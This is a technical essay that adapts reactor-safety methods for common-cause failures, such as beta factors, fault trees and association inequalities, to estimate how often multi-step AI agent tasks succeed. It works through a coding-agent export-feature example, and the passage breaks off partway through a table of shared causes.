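# Common-cause failure models for multi-step AI tasks

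## What common-cause failure is, and what a multi-step AI task is

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more parts of a system because of one shared cause. Reliability engineers, especially those who assess nuclear power plants, have studied such failures since the 1970s, because a plant with several spare pumps still loses its cooling if one flood or design error disables all of them. Similarly, an AI agent that misreads its instructions at the start of a multi-step task tends to get several steps wrong. A calculation that treats the steps as independent then gives the wrong probability of finishing the task. The engineers' methods can correct that calculation, provided that someone checks which of their assumptions apply to AI systems.

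### A run of 20 steps

A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it read and edit a program's files and run commands. Suppose a team that maintains a web application with a reports page asks a coding agent to add an export feature. The team means a button that lets a user download the rows now on the screen as a spreadsheet file. The agent needs 20 steps, including writing the database query, adding a permission check, formatting the dates, connecting the button, writing tests and updating the help page.

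The agent may misread the request and build an export of the whole database table. The query, the permission check, the tests and the help page are then all wrong for the same reason. Or the agent may lack a skill, such as operating the background job system that the application uses to produce large files. Every step that touches the job system then fails, but the other steps may be fine. The agent may also make isolated slips, such as misspelling a column heading, that are unrelated to any other step.

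A *run* is one attempt at the whole task, from instruction to final result. A *step* is a part of a run that someone can judge right or wrong separately, and N is the number of steps. A step is right only if it does what the team wanted, so a flawless query for the wrong rows counts as a failed step. The *per-step failure rate*, q, is the probability that a given step fails, averaged over all runs, whether or not other steps fail. If the agent attempted the export feature 1,000 times and got the date formatting wrong in 50 runs, q for that step would be about 0.05. Because q averages over runs in which the agent misread the request and runs in which it read it correctly, q alone doesn't show whether failures tend to occur together in the same runs.

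A *series system* works only if every part works. The export feature is close to one, since a user who downloads the wrong rows, or the right rows with scrambled dates, does not have what the team asked for. The usual first estimate for a series system is the *independence product*, the success probability that results from multiplying the parts' success rates as if they failed independently. For N steps with the same failure rate it is

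(1 − q)ᴺ

and with q = 0.05 and N = 20 it comes to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. An agent that gets 19 steps in 20 right would, on this estimate, deliver a working export feature in roughly 36 runs out of 100. The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one step leaves the odds for the others unchanged. In the export task it plainly does not: someone who finds that the query fetches the whole table should expect the tests to be wrong as well.

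A *redundant system* works if at least one part, or a stated number of parts, works. More generally, a *k-out-of-n system* works if at least k of its n parts work. Three agents that each attempt the export feature form a 1-out-of-3 system if the team keeps any version that is right. Three pressure sensors that shut down a reactor when two of them register high pressure form a 2-out-of-3 system. If each sensor failed independently with probability 0.05, the chance of two or more failing would be 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007, compared with 0.05 for a single sensor. The 20-step export task is a 20-out-of-20 system because every step must work.

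### What counts as a common cause

The definition at the start of this section is usable but loose, and the field has never agreed on a tighter one. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, compares several. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, the term covers only failures that occur concurrently in separate channels of a multiple-channel system and cause the system to fail. An agent's 20 steps are not channels in that sense, so a misread request could never count. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, covers multiple failures both inside and outside redundant arrangements, so it could apply to the export task.

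A more workable version comes from Mosleh, Rasmuson and Marshall, whose 1998 guidelines for reactor analysts (NUREG/CR-5485) set four criteria:

1. Two or more components fail or degrade, or have a deficiency that would make them fail when the plant called on them.
2. They do so within a period short enough to put the success of the mission in doubt.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism.
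4. The failures do not stem from equipment outside the components' own boundary.

These criteria apply fairly easily to an agent's run, with the steps as components and the run as the mission. Incorrect code that has not yet been executed meets the first criterion, just as an undersized valve does before an emergency. The boundary criterion excludes events such as a test server outage. An outage may well ruin six steps, but the analyst can anticipate it as a distinct event and model it separately.

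The third criterion combines two ideas. A *root cause* is the basic reason a part fails, and a *coupling factor* is what the parts have in common that lets one cause reach all of them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) gives the example of two moisture-sensitive components in a room that something at the plant makes humid. Humidity is the root cause and the shared room is the coupling factor. If one component were moved next door, the humidity would be just as harmful, but it would disable one component instead of two. In the export task, the root cause is the misreading of the word "export", and the coupling factor is that the same model carries out all the steps with the same reading of the request in its working notes.

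A real case in the same guide is closer to what happens with agents. At an American plant, a redundant safety injection system, which pumps emergency coolant into the reactor, failed to actuate because the motors on its valves were too small to open them against the pressure from the running pumps. The root cause was a design error. The coupling came from identical valves facing identical conditions, and from surveillance tests that could not reveal the fault before a real demand. Similarly, when an agent misreads the request and then writes its own tests, the tests do not reveal the error, because they check for a whole-table export and pass.

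*Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, by Wyman and Johnson, discussed the risk of identical software when digital controls were entering reactor protection systems. ("Common-mode failure" is an older name that many papers use for all common-cause failures; Rausand and Lundteigen reserve it for a subcategory.) Wyman and Johnson pointed out that hardware failures from a shared cause are often spread out in time, which had helped existing plants cope with them. Identical software in identical redundant systems can fail everywhere at once. Three copies of one model with the same prompt seem a fair modern equivalent, although a language model's output usually has some randomness, so the copies need not all fail at the same time.

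In a *cascade*, by contrast, one part's failure breaks the next. At a reactor, the cooling system for a set of pumps fails, and the pumps then overheat and stop. In the export task, the agent gives a function the wrong name in one step, and a later step that calls the function crashes. A rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to imagine repairing only the first failure. If the cooling had kept working, the pumps would have run, and if the agent had named the function correctly, the later call would have worked. But if the agent misread the request, correcting the query would still leave the tests and the help page wrong.

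The test is harder to apply when the agent's first step is to write down a plan and the misreading enters there. Every later step follows the plan, so the misreading looks like a cascade, in which the failure of one part spreads to the rest. Whether it counts as one depends on how the analyst divides the task into parts. The simplest convention is to treat the reading of the request as a condition shared by all 20 steps, not as a step itself, which makes a misreading a common cause. That seems reasonable for the export task, but it is harder to defend where later steps build heavily on earlier output, and there cascades can undermine the engineering models.

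### Why reactor engineers needed the idea

Redundancy is the standard way to get a reliable safety function out of less reliable parts, and on paper it works almost too well. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, asks how many components, each failing with probability 0.2, a designer must put in parallel to bring the system's failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplying gives the answer 15, since 0.2¹⁵ is about 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the components share a power supply, and the supply fails with probability 10⁻⁵. The system cannot be more reliable than its supply, so the true failure probability is at least 300,000 times the calculated one, and a sixteenth component would change nothing that matters. (Under the boundary criterion a reactor analyst would model the power supply as a separate event. A hidden design flaw in all 15 components would do the same damage to the sum.)

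Shared causes can dominate even when they are infrequent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide summarises 2,654 component events from American reactors between 1972 and 1981, including potential as well as actual failures. The analysts classed 2,232 as independent and 422 as dependent. Only 113 of the dependent events, about 4 per cent of the total, were classed as common-cause. The share varied widely by equipment, with common-cause events making up 11 of 72 events for reactor trip breakers and 5 of 255 for auxiliary feedwater pumps.

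Even if common causes account for only 4 per cent of each component's failures, they can make a redundant system several times more likely to fail. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If 4 per cent of each pump's failures came from a cause that always disabled both, that cause alone would disable the pair once in 2,500 demands. Plant designers had made coincidences of independent failures very rare, so the joint failures that remained were mostly dependent. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that risk studies consistently found that dependent events of various types dominated plant risk. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) described common-cause failures in particular as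 significant contributors to the frequency of core damage in most of the recent studies.

Methods for quantifying this appeared in the mid-1970s. *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (Fleming, 1974) addressed the problem for reactors, and Rausand and Lundteigen date Fleming's *beta factor* to 1975. The beta factor is the share of a part's failure probability due to a cause that fails every part in the group, like the 4 per cent for the two pumps. A 1976 risk study of a gas-cooled reactor design applied it to all redundant active components. Practice remained uneven for years. The Seabrook study of 1983 estimated its parameters from 500 reactor-years of American experience, while the Oconee study, finished a year later, omitted common-cause failures.

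Because analysts disagreed, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, ran an exercise from 1984 in which ten teams from eight countries analysed the same system, the emergency feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. The organisers fixed the data on independent failures, the system's boundaries and the criteria for success, but let the teams choose how to treat common causes. According to the American account, most of the variation that the analysts introduced arose before they chose a formula, in the qualitative work of deciding what could fail together and why. Once the teams had settled the system's logic and interpreted the data consistently, the choice among established models made little difference. According to the IAEA, a Scandinavian exercise led to the same conclusion about models.

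The 1988 guide, NUREG/CR-4780, incorporated these lessons. The Commission published it jointly with the American power industry's research institute, and Fleming was one of its six authors. Its four stages are to draw the logic of the system, find the groups of components that could fail together, choose a model and estimate its parameters from data, and calculate and interpret the result. The benchmark is a good reason to take the first two stages seriously with AI agents as well, since a wrong list of shared causes will probably do more harm than a crude formula.

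### From redundant equipment to a chain of steps

Engineers built these models mainly for redundant equipment. Fleming's title refers to redundant safety systems, the IAEA focuses its detailed analysis on active redundant components, and the 1988 guide describes dependent failures as those that defeat redundancy or diversity. A multi-step AI task is mostly a series system, so one failed step can spoil the export feature. Dependence between failures makes a bank of spare pumps less reliable, but it may raise the success rate of a chain of steps above the product of the steps' individual success rates. Anyone who borrows a formula therefore has to know which kind of system it was for. When the team adds retries, several voting agents, or a reviewer, the task gains redundancy, and the reactor engineers' experience applies more directly to those parts.

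To analyze a task like this one, the analyst first works out what must go right and whether shared causes help or hurt in that arrangement. The analyst then lists the causes, draws them into a fault tree (a diagram that derives the system's failure from basic events), and estimates their probabilities, from recorded runs wherever there are enough. The next step is to compare predicted and measured success rates. It is worth asking what a retry, a vote or a reviewer would add only after that comparison.

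## Deciding whether dependence helps or hurts

The *success rule* defines which combinations of right and wrong steps count as a finished task. It determines whether a shared cause makes a system more or less reliable than the independence product implies. An analyst therefore needs the rule before estimating any dependence, to know whether to correct the product upwards or downwards.

### Writing the success rule

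Let Sᵢ equal 1 if step i is right and 0 if it is wrong. A series system succeeds only if the product of the S's is 1, a redundant system fails only if they are all 0, and a k-out-of-n system succeeds if they add up to at least k. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the same rules to groups of AI agents, treating a chain of handoffs as a series system and two branches that feed a merge as a redundant one.

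The S's should describe the steps as they stand when the run ends. If the coding agent scrambles the dates early and repairs them later, the date formatting counts as correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the independence product as only a baseline, partly because an agent that recovers from an error can still finish the task.

Many tasks mix the two kinds of system. Suppose the team will accept the export feature if the file arrives either through the browser or through the background job system, and the agent builds both routes. Both routes need the query to be right, so the task succeeds if the query and at least one route are right.

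Suppose a task needs a correct query and at least one of two working routes. The query fails in 5 per cent of runs and each route in 20 per cent. If all three fail independently, the task succeeds with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.2²), or 0.912. If the routes tend to fail together, so that both fail in 12 per cent of runs instead of 4, success drops to 0.95 × 0.88, or 0.836, even though each route still fails in 20 per cent. If the query also fails only in runs where both routes fail, as might happen when the agent misreads the request, success rises to 0.88. Knowing that errors are correlated is therefore not enough to tell whether the correlation helps or hurts, because in this task dependence between alternatives lowers success while dependence between requirements raises it.

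### The covariance identity for two steps

Write p₁ and p₂ for the success rates of two steps, and q₁ and q₂ for their failure rates. The *covariance* of S₁ and S₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since S₁ × S₂ is 1 only in runs where both steps are right, its average is the probability that both succeed. With c for the covariance, the definition rearranges to

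P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

For failures, replace each S by 1 − S. This flips the sign of each variable's departure from its average, and in the covariance the two flips cancel. The failures therefore have the same covariance as the successes:

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + c

The remaining probability, that exactly one step fails, is p₁q₂ + q₁p₂ − 2c. Compared with independence, a positive covariance moves a probability of 2c out of runs with one failure, half to runs with none and half to runs with two. Each step fails as often as before, but the failures fall in fewer runs. This raises a series system's success probability by c, because a run with one error was already lost and a second does no further damage, but lowers a redundant system's by c, because it could have survived the single error.

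Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives an example with two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time. The covariance equals the correlation times √(p₁q₁p₂q₂), which is 0.0475 here, so Li's correlation of 0.298 gives a covariance of about 0.014.

| | Independent failures | Correlation 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps right | 0.9025 | 0.9167 |
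| Exactly one step wrong | 0.0950 | 0.0667 |
| Both steps wrong (a redundant pair fails) | 0.0025 | 0.0167 |
| At least one step wrong (a series pair fails) | 0.0975 | 0.0833 |

Dependence changes the failure probability by 0.014 in both kinds of system, but the proportional effect is much larger for the redundant pair. The redundant pair fails 6.7 times as often, while the series pair fails about 15 per cent less often.

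The correlation comes from a real pipeline, although Li did not build a redundant version of it. Six language models classified network traffic as normal or as one of four kinds of attack, then identified the specific variant of the attack. At each stage the software returned a set of candidate labels, and the stage failed if the true label was not in the set. The 0.298 is an average over two datasets. The correlation was close to zero on one and 0.58 on the other, so the average may describe neither well.

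An earlier version of the same pipeline had a correlation close to 1 because its second-stage labels were one-to-one renamings of the first-stage labels, so the two stages failed together by construction. If the team listed "the query fetches the right rows" and "the file contains the right rows" as separate steps of the export task, it would find a similarly high correlation, but only because it had counted one requirement twice.

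### How far dependence can move the answer

The step rates alone set limits on the probability that all steps succeed. These are the *Fréchet bounds*, also called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. For N steps with success rates p₁, p₂ and so on,

max(0, sum of the p's − (N − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ smallest p

The upper bound applies when failures overlap as much as possible. The task then succeeds as often as its weakest step, because the other steps fail only in runs where that step also fails. The lower bound applies when failures overlap as little as possible, so that each one falls, where possible, in a run with no other failure. If N steps each fail at rate q, the lower bound is 1 − Nq, or zero once q is 1/N or more.

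The 20-step export task with q = 0.05 is exactly at that point. If a team knows just that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, it can conclude only that the success rate for the whole task is between 0 and 0.95. Assuming the steps are independent gives 0.36, which is one possibility in that range. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a shorter example, in which four components each work 75 per cent of the time and the guaranteed minimum rate of joint success is zero.

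The bounds are much more informative when failures are rarer. Twenty steps at q = 0.01 all succeed with probability between 0.80 and 0.99, and the independence product is 0.818. The most unfavourable dependence could therefore lower the probability of success by less than two percentage points, while favourable dependence could raise it by about 17. More generally, if Nq is well below 1, the independence product lies close to the worst case for a series system, so a team that only wants a cautious estimate could use it without modelling dependence.

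Dependence can make a redundant system fail far more often, because the probability that all its parts fail can be as high as the smallest of their failure rates. Three attempts that each fail 5 per cent of the time would all fail once in 8,000 tasks if they were independent, but once in 20, or 400 times as often, if they always failed together. Multiplying the failure rates, which assumes independence, therefore gives a redundant system a failure probability close to the best case.

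### From two steps to many

A positive covariance settles the matter for two steps. For three or more, the analyst needs a stronger condition, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, worked out at Boeing's research laboratories. The journal article *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) develops the general theory. Random variables T₁, …, Tₙ are *associated* if

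Cov(f(T₁, …, Tₙ), g(T₁, …, Tₙ)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions f and g that never decrease when one of the T's increases (and for which the covariance exists). In a run, f and g could be any two scores that never get worse when a wrong step becomes right, such as the number of right steps or whether steps 1 to 5 are all right. If the steps are associated, then no two such scores have a negative covariance.

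The inequality for a series system follows in a few lines. Take S₁ as f and the product of all the other S's as g. Association gives

P(all succeed) ≥ p₁ × P(steps 2 to N succeed)

Applying the same argument to steps 2 to N factors out p₂, and repeating it leaves only the independence product on the right. If the success indicators S are associated, so are the failure indicators 1 − S, and the probability that all steps fail is also at least the product of their failure rates. The contrast between series and redundant systems therefore holds for any number of associated steps.

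Nobody could check every pair of functions against recorded runs, but two properties that Esary and colleagues prove make this unnecessary in many cases. Independent variables are associated, and so are any non-decreasing functions of associated variables. Suppose a step in the export task is right if the agent read the request correctly, has the skill the step needs, and makes no slip. If the reading, the skills and the slips vary independently across runs, then each step's outcome is a non-decreasing function of independent conditions, so the outcomes are associated. Most of the engineers' models have this form, in which a good condition never makes a step less likely to be right.

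The argument fails if some condition helps one step and harms another. An agent with a limited budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes) may use so many on the query that it has too few left for the tests, or the reverse. In the extreme case, two steps each succeed half the time but never in the same run, so assuming independence gives a success rate of 1/4 when the true rate is 0. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use this case to show that accurate confidence estimates for each step do not give an accurate estimate for the whole run.

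Association between steps can also make the true success rate much higher than the independence product. Suppose each run has its own quality level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each step in the run succeeds independently with that probability. Each step then succeeds half the time on average. For 20 steps, the independence product is about one in a million, but the true success rate is 1/21 because a few runs have a quality close to 1 and often get every step right.

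*Grounded Scaling* (2026) also points out that correlation can put success above or below the product. It claims that success still falls exponentially with the number of steps unless some runs are certain to get every step right. The example seems to contradict this, because no run is certain to succeed, yet success after N steps is 1/(N + 1), which falls much more slowly than an exponential. The claim would hold if quality always stayed below some fixed level less than 1. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured chains of calls to software services and found success well above the product, although part of the gap arises because its grading ignores some failed steps.

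Association also gives a lower bound on the reliability of mixed systems. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of parts whose joint failure makes the system fail. The export task with two routes has two such sets, the query alone and both routes together. The task succeeds if at least one part in each set works, so it behaves like a series of redundant groups. Esary and colleagues show that, when the parts are associated, the system is at least as reliable as the product of the groups' reliabilities. In the example with coupled routes, that product was 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836, while the true reliability was 0.88 when the query's failures overlapped with those of the routes. The analyst must account for dependence within each group, but can ignore dependence between groups without overestimating the system's reliability.

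### Why positive correlations between pairs are not enough

It is tempting to replace association with something easier to measure, such as a table of correlations between every pair of steps. If they are all positive, surely the series system benefits? Li gives a counterexample with three steps that each fail half the time. Every pair fails together in 27 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent under independence, so every pairwise correlation is 0.08. Two quite different patterns fit these numbers:

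| Number of wrong steps in the run | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| P(at least one step fails) | 0.73 | 0.96 |

If the steps were independent, the probability that at least one fails would be 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The probability is lower for pattern A and higher for pattern B, even though both have the same step rates and pairwise correlations, so no amount of data on pairs of steps could distinguish them.

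An identity that Bhardwaj and colleagues prove for any number of steps locates the trouble. For three steps it reads

P(all succeed) − p₁p₂p₃ = Cov(S₁, S₂S₃) + p₁ × Cov(S₂, S₃)

In pattern B, the covariance of S₂ and S₃ is +0.02, as the pairwise table shows. Steps 2 and 3 both succeed in 27 per cent of runs, but step 1 usually fails in those runs, so the covariance between S₁ and the product S₂S₃ is −0.095. The right-hand side is therefore −0.095 + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.085, and the success rate is 0.125 − 0.085 = 0.04.

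Pattern B requires most runs to have exactly one wrong step out of three, and it's hard to think of a coding agent that would behave this way. Still, a team that has only pairwise correlations should either give a reason to believe in association, such as a list of shared conditions that never harm a step, or count the clean runs directly.

### Whether correlated errors make long tasks worse

The result for series systems and the common claim that correlated errors are what makes long tasks so hard for AI agents usually rest on different comparisons, although they seem to contradict each other.

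If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a slip, the run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or 0.818. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the agent misreads the goal, which spoils every step, the success rate falls to 0.98 × 0.818, or 0.802, because the task now has another way to fail.

The misreading also lowers each step's probability of being right to 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.9702. A team that looked only at these rates and multiplied them would predict that all 20 steps are right with probability 0.9702²⁰, or 0.546, while the true probability is 0.802.

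| | Success rate of each step | Success rate of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips only | 0.990 | 0.818 |
| Slips plus a 2% chance of a misread goal | 0.970 | 0.802 |
| The same step rate, with independent failures | 0.970 | 0.546 |

Whether the shared cause lowers success depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Adding the misreading while leaving the slips unchanged lowers success by 1.6 points. If the step rates stay at 0.970 and only the arrangement of the failures changes, the shared cause makes success about 26 points higher than it would be with independent failures. A team deciding whether to work on misread goals needs the first comparison, while a team predicting whole-run success from per-step scores needs the second.

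Whether step failures share a cause also affects how much eliminating them helps the run. Eliminating misread goals would raise every step's success rate from 0.970 to 0.990 and the run's from 0.802 to 0.818. If the same extra step failures had occurred independently, eliminating them would have produced the same change in each step's success rate but raised the run's from 0.546 to 0.818.

A mistaken derivation can make the common claim look like a theorem. It starts from a correct fact: if every pair of steps has failure covariance c, the variance of the number of failed steps is Nq(1 − q) + N(N − 1)c, which grows faster than N. It then concludes that

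P(all succeed) ≤ exp(−Nq − cN(N − 1)/2)

so that positive covariance would push success below the independent case. Two steps are enough to refute this. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.01, the true success rate is 0.9² + 0.01, or 0.82. The supposed upper bound is exp(−0.21), or 0.811.

The error is one of sign. Inclusion–exclusion, the standard formula for the probability that at least one of several events happens, gives

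P(all succeed) = 1 − (sum of the q's) + (sum over pairs of P(both fail)) − …

Covariance increases the pair terms, which enter with a plus sign. The variance was right, but at a fixed average a larger variance usually means more runs with many failures and more with none. The bound fails badly when dependence is stronger. If 20 steps always fail together, and do so in 10 per cent of runs, the success rate is 0.9, but the formula would put it below six in a billion.

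Positively associated failures therefore cannot explain a success rate that falls faster with task length than the product of the actual step rates. Instead, later steps may be harder, the agent may get worse as its working notes fill up, or the step rate may come from short tasks that resemble the long ones less than the analyst assumed.

### Multiplying conditional success rates

There is a way to multiply that needs no assumption about dependence at all. By the definition of conditional probability, two steps both succeed with probability P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did). Repeating this for each further step gives the *chain rule*:

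P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

where each factor is the success rate of a step in runs where all earlier steps were right. This is exact for any pattern of dependence. In Li's pattern B the factors are 0.5, 0.54 and about 0.148, and their product is 0.04, the correct answer.

In the example with the misread goal, step 1 succeeds with probability 0.9702. A misreading would have made step 1 fail, so if step 1 succeeds, the agent read the goal correctly and each later step succeeds with probability 0.99. By the chain rule, the probability that all 20 steps succeed is 0.9702 × 0.99¹⁹, or 0.802. The independence product is lower because it counts the risk of misreading 20 times instead of once.

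The chain rule is also a good check on intuitions about cascades. Suppose each step fails 1 per cent of the time while the run is clean, but after the first failure every later step fails half the time. The last step then fails in 9.5 per cent of runs on average, and multiplying the 20 average rates predicts a success rate of about 0.33. The true rate is 0.99²⁰, or 0.818, exactly as it would be with no cascade. In a strict series system whatever happens after the first failure is irrelevant to success, although it may matter a great deal to whoever has to clean up. (If the agent can repair earlier mistakes, the cascade matters again, because it makes repair harder.)

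Real agents seem to perform worse after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time overall, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for some of this difference, since they produce more failed edits and make recovery harder. The reason doesn't matter for the arithmetic, because a success rate averaged over all runs includes those with earlier errors. It can therefore be well below the rate in runs with no earlier errors, which is the rate the chain rule requires.

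Li draws the same distinction for guarantees. If each of 20 steps fails in at most 5 per cent of all runs, the highest probability of success that can be guaranteed for the whole run is the lower Fréchet bound, which is zero. If each step fails at most 5 per cent of the time *given that every earlier step was right*, the guarantee is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The second guarantee is higher because the conditional rates contain information about how the failures combine.

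That information is harder to get than an ordinary step score, because testing each step separately from a prepared starting point does not supply it. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) warns that an error rate averaged over standalone inputs may not apply to the states that earlier stages produce, and that the factors in the product may not equal standalone success rates. In the export task, a tester who gives the agent a correct query and a clear description of the rows may remove the misreading that would have made the agent get the permission check wrong. The conditional rate for the permission check has to come from whole runs in which the agent got every earlier step right, and each further step leaves fewer of those runs to count.

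## Listing the shared causes and drawing the fault tree

When a long task has too few clean runs to use the chain rule, an analyst can instead use a fault tree to estimate the probability of success. The analyst lists what can go wrong, estimates a probability for each cause, and works out which combinations would make the task fail.

### How a fault tree works

A fault tree starts from one unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works down to *basic events*, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The failure of a series system is therefore an OR of its parts' failures, and the failure of a redundant system is an AND.

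In the version of the export task with two delivery routes, the top event is that the user cannot get the right file. Below it is an OR gate with two inputs: the query is wrong, or both routes fail. The second input is an AND gate over the failure of the browser route and the failure of the job route. With Q, B and J for the three basic events, + for "or" and · for "and",

top event = Q + B·J

whose two terms are the minimal cut sets already described, {Q} and {B, J}.

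In a larger tree, the same basic event often appears in several places, so the analyst has to simplify the expression, mostly with two rules. The first is X·X = X, since an event that appears under two gates still occurs only once. The second is X + X·Y = X, since X alone is enough to cause the failure whether or not Y occurs.

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities. This still assumes independence, but between causes instead of steps. That assumption is usually easier to defend, although a hard task may well make both misreadings and slips more likely.

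The quickest way to combine the cut sets is the *rare-event approximation*, which adds their probabilities. For the export task, with Q at 0.05 and each route's failure at 0.2, the sum is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. The exact answer is 0.05 + 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.088, because the sum double-counts runs in which both cut sets occur. This error hardly matters at the low failure probabilities seen in reactors, but it can be large at an agent's failure rates. For 20 independent steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.0, while the true failure probability is 0.64.

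When no basic event belongs to more than one cut set, the exact formula is

P(top event) = 1 − (1 − P(C₁)) × (1 − P(C₂)) × …

where the C's are the cut sets. When cut sets overlap, this formula slightly overstates the risk. The earlier 2-out-of-3 pressure sensors have three overlapping cut sets, one for each pair, and the formula gives 0.00748 instead of the exact 0.00725. Software handles larger trees by inclusion–exclusion, or by taking a shared event as true, then as false, and weighting the two results.

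### Finding the groups that can fail together

Reactor analysts first draw the fault tree as if no common causes existed, with a basic event for each component's failure. They then look for common-cause component groups. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on its standardized plant models describes such a group as a set of components that have a high potential to fail together and are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment.

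In the qualitative part of the screening, the analyst lists what each component shares with the others and drops the combinations that share nothing important. In the quantitative part, the analyst gives each remaining group a deliberately high probability of joint failure and checks whether the top event becomes noticeably more likely. If it doesn't, the analyst can drop the group.

For every group that survives, the analyst replaces events such as "pump 1 fails" with an OR gate over "pump 1 fails by itself" and each common-cause event that includes pump 1. Any common-cause event that also includes pump 2 goes beneath pump 2 under the same label, because the simplification rules merge two events only if they have the same name.

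The 1988 guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission demonstrates the procedure on an auxiliary feedwater system, the backup that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators when the main supply fails. Its analysts drew a component-level tree, extended it for the motor-operated valves and for the pumps and their motor drives, and calculated the result with three parametric models. They estimated separate parameters for the pumps and for the machines that drive them, which makes sense because two pumps of the same make can share a design fault even if an electric motor drives one and a steam turbine drives the other.

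A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the extension changes the cut sets. Suppose the system has two trains, each with one pump and one valve, and either train can supply enough water. Each pump fails once in 100 demands and each valve once in 200. Of the pumps' failures, 4 per cent come from causes that disable both pumps, and 4 per cent of the valves' failures come from causes that disable both valves.

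| Minimal cut set | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Pump 1 and pump 2, each by itself | 9.2 |
| Pump 1 and valve 2, each by itself | 4.6 |
| Valve 1 and pump 2, each by itself | 4.6 |
| Valve 1 and valve 2, each by itself | 2.3 |
| A common cause fails both pumps | 40 |
| A common cause fails both valves | 20 |

The total is about 81 failures per 100,000 demands, and common causes account for 60 of them, or 74 per cent. If the analyst had left out the last two rows and used each component's full failure rate in the first four, the predicted total would have been 22.5. The tree has no common-cause event for a pump and a valve together, because the screening found nothing they share. If a flood could reach both, the analyst would have to add that event.

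All 20 steps of the export task come from the same model, so grouping steps by model puts them all in one group and gives the analyst very little information. It is more useful to group steps that depend on the same reading of the request, need the same skill, rely on the same document, or call the same tool. Reactor analysts can also make groups too broad. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that uncertainties in its common-cause modelling could in some cases lead it to overestimate the potential for joint failure, which could affect decisions.

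### Naming a cause or leaving it in a parameter

*Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum* (Krcal and Bäckström, 2014) describes two ways to include dependent failures in a fault tree. The analyst can add the root cause as a new basic event (*explicit* modelling), or define a common-cause group and let a parametric model supply the joint failures (*implicit* modelling).

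In an explicit model of the export task, "the agent misreads the request" is a basic event with its own probability, and it appears in the fault tree under every step that a misreading would spoil. An implicit model has events such as "steps 3, 7 and 12 fail together", without specifying a cause. A formula with one or a few parameters, such as the beta factor, gives their probabilities.

Explicit modelling suits a cause that the analyst can name, when the parts it affects are known and someone can estimate its frequency. It is also better when the affected parts differ, because Krcal and Bäckström's method requires the events in a group to be identical, with the same reliability parameters. That is reasonable for two pumps of the same make, but not for an agent that writes code and another that reviews it. Implicit modelling suits the remaining causes, which may be too numerous or obscure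 to list, if the parts are alike and there are enough records of joint failures.

Listing the shared causes explicitly can also reduce the number of events in the tree. For a group of three pumps, the software that Krcal and Bäckström discuss splits the failure of pump A into four events: A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three. A group of n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 such events in total, so a group of 20 steps has 1,048,575. An explicit tree for the same 20 steps, with five named causes and one independent slip per step, has 25.

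A fault tree can include both named shared causes and a common-cause parameter if the analyst uses them for different failures. The 1988 guide from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines common-cause failures as only those dependent failures whose causes are not already basic events in the model. By that definition, failures caused by a misread request stop being common-cause failures once the tree includes the misreading as a basic event. The parameter then covers only the joint failures that the named causes don't explain. An analyst who estimates it from all joint failures, including those with a named cause, will count some of them twice.

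Reactor engineers have also tried to make risk models more accurate by explicitly including failure causes when they estimate common-cause parameters. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) discusses this approach.

For an AI agent, it seems sensible to name the few causes that affect many steps and use one parameter to cover the rest. A log of the agent's messages and tool calls often contains enough detail to identify a cause, whereas an old maintenance record about a stuck valve may not.

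### Shared causes in an agent's run

Five causes are worth checking in almost any multi-step task.

| Cause | Steps it reaches | Typical signs in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Misread goal | Every step whose correctness depends on what the team meant | The steps agree with one another but not with the request, and the agent's own tests pass |
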